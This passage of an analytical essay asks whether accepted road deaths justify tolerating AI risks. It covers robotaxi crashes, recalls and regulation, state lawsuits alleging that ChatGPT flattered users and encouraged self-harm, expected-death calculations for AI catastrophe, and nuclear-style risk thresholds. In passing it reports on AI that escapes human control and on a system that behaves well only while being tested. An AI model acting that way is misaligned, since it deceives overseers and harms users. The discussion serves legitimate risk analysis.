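- San Francisco, January 2025: a Tesla hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The crash tracker Humanoid Liability puts the Tesla's speed at about 95 mph and reports that police arrested its driver for vehicular manslaughter.
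- Tempe, Arizona, September 2025: a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to turn, by Waymo's account. A second vehicle then struck the rider.
- Dallas, August 2026: an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, according to the police's preliminary account. Waymo reported that its car slowed and touched him at about 5 mph.

These crashes have not tested Mawakana's prediction, which concerns a death that a robotaxi causes.

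### Reasons for a stricter standard

Koopman accepts positive risk balance, meaning that a fleet is safer than human drivers overall, as a minimum. Once a fleet meets it, he thinks it wrong to delay deployment just to improve overall safety further. But he also wants the fleet to meet several other conditions, and he would not let a good result on one make up for failure on another.

One condition is that driverless cars should not shift risk onto a particular group, because a lower total number of deaths is not enough to make a risk fair. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. Drivers killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022, so the new toll would be about 22,600, little more than half of all road deaths that year. The cars would easily pass the test of positive risk balance, but pedestrians who could not afford to ride in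 them would face three times the danger so that other people could be safer. Koopman stresses that his case is hypothetical, and Waymo's record shows no such shift, since injuries to pedestrians fell even more than injuries overall.

He also wants machines to avoid behavior for which a human driver would lose her license. In another of his examples, driverless cars replace all human drivers and cut yearly deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject this, and rightly. Banning the cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, so a ban would be very hard to defend if it were the only alternative. In practice, engineers could see from so clear a pattern what to fix, and regulators could keep the cars away from schools until the engineers had fixed it.

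Driverless cars also differ from human drivers because they share software. Every car that runs the same program may make the same mistake, whereas a person's bad habit affects only her own driving. In November 2026, three Waymos drove into the same construction closure on a California freeway. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company issued the recall after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. A software update can also introduce a new fault across the fleet at once, so a good safety record with one version is imperfect evidence that the next version is safe.

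One repair can reach every car that shares the same software, an advantage over human drivers, who can't all be corrected at once. But that advantage depends on the repair working. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the new software. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, but a person who kept passing stopped school buses after a warning could expect to lose her license even if she had never hit a child.

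Koopman's last concern is that cheap robotaxis could increase total driving and draw passengers from buses and trains, which are safer per passenger mile. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but that threshold is wrong. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose (1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6). Waymo's margin is therefore larger than it claims where its cars replace human drivers. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, may replace no human driving. Such trips add some risk however safe the car is, and whether they are worth it depends on what passengers gain from them.

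### Other ways to prevent the same deaths

Road deaths can be reduced without robotaxis, which is easy to miss when robotaxis are compared only with current American drivers. Sweden, with human drivers, already has roughly a third as many deaths per mile as the United States, so a robotaxi that cut the American rate by two thirds would only roughly match it. Lower speeds and safer road designs also protect people in every car, including those who will never ride in a robotaxi.

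Waymo answers that society does not have to choose between robotaxis and safer roads, since private investors pay for its cars and safer roads would help the cars too. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop robotaxis in order to build better roads, but it is less convincing if officials use the promise of robotaxis as an excuse to put off other safety measures. Those measures could also prevent the deaths that robotaxis prevent, which weakens the argument for tolerating robotaxis' faults.

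In an essay for The New York Times, Slotkin compared the choice to a medical trial. He relied on earlier Waymo data covering nearly 100 million miles, which eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* summarizes. Researchers sometimes end a trial early because a treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong, and Slotkin thinks the evidence for driverless cars is approaching that point. But researchers also end trials early when a treatment causes unexpected harm, so the same comparison can support taking the cars off the road.

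Whether the comparison with clinical trials supports a stricter standard for driverless cars depends on details that trials settle in advance. Researchers decide beforehand what result would make them stop, an independent board usually monitors the data, and patients have agreed to take part. Driverless cars have no agreed stopping rule, the company collects most of the data, and a cyclist riding beside a robotaxi hasn't agreed to take part. The system being tested also changes with each software update. The large fall in injuries still counts in favor of driverless cars, but these differences are a reason for outside monitoring and for expanding in stages.

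### What the law requires

British law sets a stricter standard for self-driving vehicles than matching the average human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to improve road safety overall. In 2025, the government said it planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

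The British standard is less of a double standard than it seems, because the law already treats people as careless if they drive below the level of a competent and careful driver. Many people fall short of that level some of the time, and the average human crash rate includes their crashes. Parliament has applied the same level to driverless cars, without allowing for the lapses that go unpunished in human drivers.

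In California, regulators have acted on dangerous behavior before anyone was hurt. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety." The department cited the three cars in the construction zone and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action.

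Waymo pointed out that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but it also restricted its freeway service in other states. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to California freeways. The ban could lead to more deaths if passengers switch to more dangerous human drivers for those trips. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it cannot show whether the ban has this effect.

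## Whether the comparison extends to chatbots and advanced AI

The argument's third premise goes well beyond driverless cars by treating AI's risks in general as the same kind of risk as road crashes. Some are similar, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, which may injure one person, much as a crash does. But unlike a road crash, an engineered pathogen or an AI system that people could no longer control might kill millions at once.

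### Harm to one person at a time

On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states also claim that OpenAI designed it to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for children. It also says that no system is perfect (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026).

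No road or chatbot is perfectly safe. Sweden's Vision Zero policy treats the danger of roads as a reason to ask more of road designers. On the same principle, a chatbot company would have to plan for a distressed teenager who believes whatever she reads.

If chatbots contribute to deaths, those deaths resemble road deaths in that most happen separately and leave society able to learn from them. One faulty update can reach every user, though, just as it can reach every robotaxi in a fleet. But the road toll works as a benchmark only because researchers can count the deaths, measure how much people drive and compare different kinds of drivers. They cannot yet do any of this well for chatbots.

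Deaths caused by chatbots are hard to count because a chatbot's part in a death is rarely obvious. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,000 of every 100 million chatbot users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would leave conversations behind. In practice, some conversations may make things worse and others may delay a death. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public list of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it includes only the cases that journalists chose to cover.

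Exposure is also hard to measure. Miles suit driving because a person who drives twice as far runs roughly twice the risk. OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. A parent can learn little from either figure about the risk to a lonely 14-year-old who talks to it for four hours a night. If nearly all the risk falls on one user in a thousand, the death rate per user will look low even if the product is very dangerous for those few.

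Whether a chatbot saves lives also depends on what it replaces. The alternative to its medical advice might be a doctor, a search engine, a worried relative or nothing. Suppose a chatbot persuades 100 seriously ill people to go to hospital who would have stayed at home, and 20 to stay at home who would have gone. It has probably saved lives compared with no advice, but probably led to more deaths than a nurse on a telephone line who would have sent all 120 to hospital. People who say that society should accept deaths from chatbots because it accepts them from cars are therefore proposing a limit without a way to tell whether chatbots already exceed it.

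### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best case for the road precedent is that AI will spread gradually, as cars and electricity did, and that experience, rules and liability will make it safer on the way. This argument does not depend on a death count. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan develop it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to change how they work. A new method may arrive suddenly, but the later steps have historically taken decades, especially where errors are dangerous.

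One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which slows adoption enough for people to find the faults.

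Kapoor and Narayanan also think that companies often have good commercial reasons to be careful. Among developers of driverless cars, Waymo had the strongest reputation for safety and became the leader, while Cruise lost its permits and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they see a role for regulation too, and list industries, from meatpacking to steamboats, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the harm.

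Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, puts more weight on experience. At a 2023 conference, he said that society would have no cars, and be worse off, if people had considered only crashes and injuries rather than the benefits, according to Fortune (2023). In *Superagency* (2025), Hoffman and Greg Beato recommend "iterative deployment", releasing AI systems widely and correcting them as people use them. In *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), Hoffman told an interviewer that innovation is not only unsafe but "actually leads to safety", and gave the example of cars, which can go faster today partly because of better brakes, airbags, bumpers and seat belts.

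The book's introduction, which appeared online as *The Techo-Humanist Compass*, uses the car as an example of a technology that people once feared too much. Critics complained that unmarried men were saving for Model Ts instead of finding wives, a worry that now looks quaint. People also feared, correctly, that cars would kill large numbers of people, but the introduction does not mention this.

The history of safety equipment also supports Hoffman less than his examples suggest. Engineers showed in the 1950s that airbags could work, but the US did not require them in all new passenger cars until 1998, according to *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026). Carmakers argued at each step that new rules were premature and that buyers would choose safety if they wanted it, yet buyers mostly compared price, fuel economy and styling. Companies invented much of the equipment, but it took laws to put it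 in every car. The precedent therefore supports learning from experience when someone can make companies act on the lessons.

A similar disagreement surrounds driverless cars. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that advocates who wanted to slow their deployment in 2017 were wrong to think delay would make the public safer, since the cars are now far safer than human drivers. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the technology took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how far companies could expand at each stage. The good record came from a slow rollout, so it is weak evidence of how safe a fast one would have been.

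Chatbots are a test of this argument because they can avoid the caution that slows other medical tools. A hospital will examine a sepsis predictor before buying it, but a patient can ask a general-purpose chatbot about her symptoms without waiting for any such review. Kapoor and Narayanan expect some uses of AI to resemble transport, where people can usually trace an injury to a faulty product, and others to resemble social media, where researchers still dispute the causes of harm. The harms that the states allege look more like those of social media. Courts and regulators can learn much less from a harm when nobody can establish its cause.

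### Expected deaths from a catastrophe

Xinhua reports that some of the states want courts to restrict self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values. That demand reflects a different fear, that very capable AI could escape human control or help someone build a weapon that kills on a vast scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

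Expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, seem to put this danger on the same scale as the road:

- A 1 in 7,000 chance of extinction each year: 8,200,000,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 1.2 million expected deaths a year, about the same as the road toll.
- A 10% chance of extinction: 0.10 × 8,200,000,000 = 820 million expected deaths, or about 700 years of road deaths at the current toll.

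The 10% figure is an illustration that falls between the survey's median and mean, and it is a total chance, not an annual one. Even a 1% total chance would mean expected deaths equal to about 70 years of road deaths. The extinction risk that many AI researchers estimate is therefore far larger than the road toll people cite to defend it.

If the yearly chance of extinction were exactly 1 in 7,000, the average person's individual risk would be the same as on the road today, but the societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people, would be very different. If road deaths were independent, the yearly toll would typically differ from its average by only about 1,100 (√1,160,000). Real tolls vary more, because recessions and pandemics affect many drivers at once, but they stay within a fairly narrow range. The yearly toll from extinction would also average about 1.2 million, but it would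 be either zero or 8.2 billion, with a standard deviation of about 98 million (8.2 billion × √(1/7,000)).

Road deaths occur at a predictable rate, so ambulance services, insurers and engineers can prepare for them, and next year's drivers benefit from what investigators learn about this year's crashes. Starr assumed that societies find the right level of risk by trial and error, which requires them to survive their errors. With uncontrolled AI, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), "we may have only one shot at getting this right." If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 7,000, humanity would have a 98.6% chance of surviving a century, so even a hundred safe years would hardly show that the risk was lower.

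A death is arguably just as bad for the victim whether she dies alone or with a million others. This is a reasonable objection to treating a plane crash as worse than the same number of road deaths, and to Britain's stricter limit for accidents with many deaths. Extinction is different because nobody would remain to recover and no one would be born afterwards. About 130 million people are born each year, so a thousand years at that rate would bring 130 billion more lives. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for those people never to exist, but those who think it is not can still care that extinction would end everything living people hope to pass on.

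Kapoor and Narayanan reject the calculation because they think its probabilities have no sound basis. An insurer can price a car policy using data from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. As a result, forecasters' estimates vary widely. At the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the audience's median answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%, although people who attend such an event are not typical.

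Kapoor and Narayanan also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions on a vast scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers can watch an asteroid without bringing it closer, while some of the evidence about advanced AI may come only from building it. They answer that a system has to perform well in low-stakes work before anyone gives it power over important decisions. This is a good safeguard against a system that fails openly, but a weaker one against a system that behaves well only while people are testing it, a problem they expect engineers to be able to manage.

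Their doubts about the probabilities also weaken the case for using road deaths as a precedent. If the chance of catastrophe could be zero or 10%, nobody can claim that it is as low as the risk from traffic.

### Whether AI's benefits could justify more risk

Defenders of the precedent can reply that AI's benefits might also be much larger than those of the car. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths through better medicine, it would save 6 million lives a year, about five times the number who die on the roads. At that rate, it would take roughly 137 years to offset the 820 million expected deaths from a 10% chance of extinction, but less than a year and a half to offset those from a 0.1% chance. Benefits of that size could justify a real risk if expected deaths were all that mattered.

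Even then, developers could usually build advanced AI later, after more work on safety, rather than now or never. In this example, a year's delay would cause 6 million deaths, or 0.07% of the world's population. The delay would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Much of the disagreement is about whether it would lower the chance by that much. Hoffman thinks global coordination is so difficult that other countries would carry on regardless, in which case a pause in one country might achieve little.

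The sum also leaves out who bears the risk. A patient can accept a dangerous operation because she expects to benefit from it, but everyone alive would share the risk of extinction from AI, including people who may never use it and had no say in how companies built it.

### A stricter use of accident risk

US nuclear regulators also started from everyday risks, but reached the opposite conclusion from people who cite road deaths as a precedent. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that, for an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.

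In the 1980s, an American's chance of dying in an accident was roughly 5 in 10,000 a year, which gives:

- 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million a year.

A second goal applied the same percentage to deaths from cancer. The goals influenced later rules but were not regulations themselves. The percentage did not follow from the accident statistics, and many people in the industry wanted 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk. The NRC decided that a new source of danger should add almost nothing to what people already faced, whereas the road argument would allow a new technology to pose as much danger as the existing one.

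If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. To meet the NRC's figure, that chance could be no more than 1 in 2 million a year. This equates to 4,100 expected deaths a year, and the road toll is about 280 times higher. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years would be about 20,000 times the NRC's limit. The NRC designed its figure for people living near a single plant, so an event that could kill everyone arguably calls for a lower limit.

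Strict limits can also cause deaths. If safety rules make nuclear power too expensive and a country burns coal instead, air pollution may kill more people than reactors would have. Keeping a medical AI system out of hospitals could likewise lead to more deaths than allowing it. This objection to strict limits is strongest when the new technology replaces something dangerous and the worst accident it could cause is limited.

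### Proposed limits for AI

AI companies have mostly avoided stating how much risk they would accept. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreement let them define those thresholds by what a model can do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. This is called a "capability threshold". A "risk threshold" instead sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm.

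Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies should define risk thresholds and use them to set capability thresholds. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it finds is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Because current estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They consider governments the most legitimate bodies to set the risk thresholds.

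They offer a method for choosing an acceptable level of risk but do not choose one. Regulators elsewhere have set limits by looking at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, by copying other industries or, less often, by weighing costs against benefits. Copying would not settle much, because existing limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators treat as acceptable ranges from 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion, or 100,000 times lower, for certain fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

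Companies would also have to decide what to compare their systems with. Many prefer to measure marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to existing danger. A driver can't defend speeding by saying that other drivers are likely to speed, but Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could justify its own recklessness this way if the comparison includes competitors' expected models.

Later reviews suggest that practice has changed little. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) returns to Starr and argues that AI safety work still has not answered "How safe is safe enough?" *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy referred to "acceptable" risk without quantifying it and had no criteria for misalignment. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026),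 developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds and measure marginal risk against different baselines. Researchers have begun to work on quantitative risk tiers and on models of how particular disasters might unfold.

### What the public would tolerate

Public opinion could help fill this gap, but pollsters have seldom asked people what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults about AI's benefits and risks, when advanced AI might arrive and how to govern its development. Answers to such questions can show whether people are worried, but not how much risk they would accept. A person who thinks catastrophe unlikely might still refuse the risk, while one who thinks it fairly likely might accept it because she hopes AI will lead to a cure for her illness.

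The popularity of chatbots cannot show that their users have accepted the risk of an AI catastrophe, because someone who stops using a chatbot remains just as exposed to that risk as everyone else. Driving is better, though still poor, evidence of the risk people accept, since a commuter who gives up her car at least avoids the risks of driving it.

Researchers could ask people directly how much risk they would accept from AI, as Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues did for 30 activities and technologies in 1978. But few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 2 million. As with Calabresi's deity, their answers might also depend on whether the survey gave the risk to one person or the total number of deaths. A useful survey would have to present the risk in several ways, describe the benefits and the option of waiting, and check whether people's answers stayed the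 same.
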